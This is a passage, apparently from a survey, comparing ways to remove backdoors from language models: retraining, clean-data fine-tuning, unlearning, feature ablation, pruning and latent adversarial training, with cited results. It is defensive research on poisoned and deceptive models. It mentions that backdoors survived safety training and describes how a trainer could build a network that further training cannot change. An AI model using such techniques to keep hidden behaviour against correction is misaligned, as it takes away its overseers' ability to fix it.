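| Retraining without the bad examples | Which examples are bad | The remaining data and a full training run |
| Further training on good data | None, but knowing the trigger or subject helps | Good examples |
| Unlearning | Which examples are bad | Access to the weights |
| Switching off internal features | The trigger | Tools for analysing the network |
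| Pruning | None, except to check the result | Willingness to lose some ability |
| Calculating answers from random queries | None | A simple, known form for the correct rule |

Retraining is the most reliable repair. It can work even if the developer misses some of the bad examples, as long as too few remain to plant the backdoor again. The main drawback is the cost of retraining a large model.

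If a developer splits the training data among 50 models that vote, removing a single bad example takes less computation because the developer has to retrain only one model. But removing 250 bad examples scattered at random would mean retraining nearly all 50.

Further training on clean data takes less computation than retraining from scratch, but its effects vary. It removed some of the backdoors described earlier and only slowly weakened others. Training on good answers can also leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors could survive standard safety training.

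A dishonest trainer can even make a network that further training doesn't change. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network has a version of similar size that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent. This is roughly like storing each weight as the median of three identical copies. Changing any one copy doesn't change the median, so the gradient is zero for every copy. However, a developer would probably notice that training had no effect.

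A more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs a network's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and trains the network to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites evidence that the method improved backdoor removal even when the trigger was unknown, at least in the models tested.

Unlearning adjusts a trained model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain examples. If bad data moved the parameters by about −εH⁻¹g, adding εH⁻¹g should move them back. This can work for a few wrong labels in a simple spam filter. With a backdoor, the clean data barely constrain the model's response to the trigger, so the curvature H is close to zero in that direction of parameter space and the approximation fails. Calculating H⁻¹ for billions of parameters is also impractical.

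Many methods therefore use shortcuts, such as training in reverse to raise the loss on the bad examples. This makes the wrong answer less likely but doesn't teach the model the right one, and it's unclear when to stop. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. They failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget.

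Two studies from 2026 tried to disable the backdoor inside the network instead. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features could suppress the switch. The researchers could find these features only because they already knew the trigger.

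*ToxScreen* tested pruning, which deletes parts of the network. Deleting half the attention heads, the parts that relate tokens to one another, cut the success rate of backdoors designed to bypass refusals from about 21% to 10%. The models kept about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Backdoors that made answers strongly negative were harder to remove. Deleting half the heads or other layers lowered their success rate from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of general ability. Deleting 90% raised their measured success rate to between 61% and 81% and reduced the MMLU score to chance, though the judge scoring the answers may have misclassified some garbled ones as negative.
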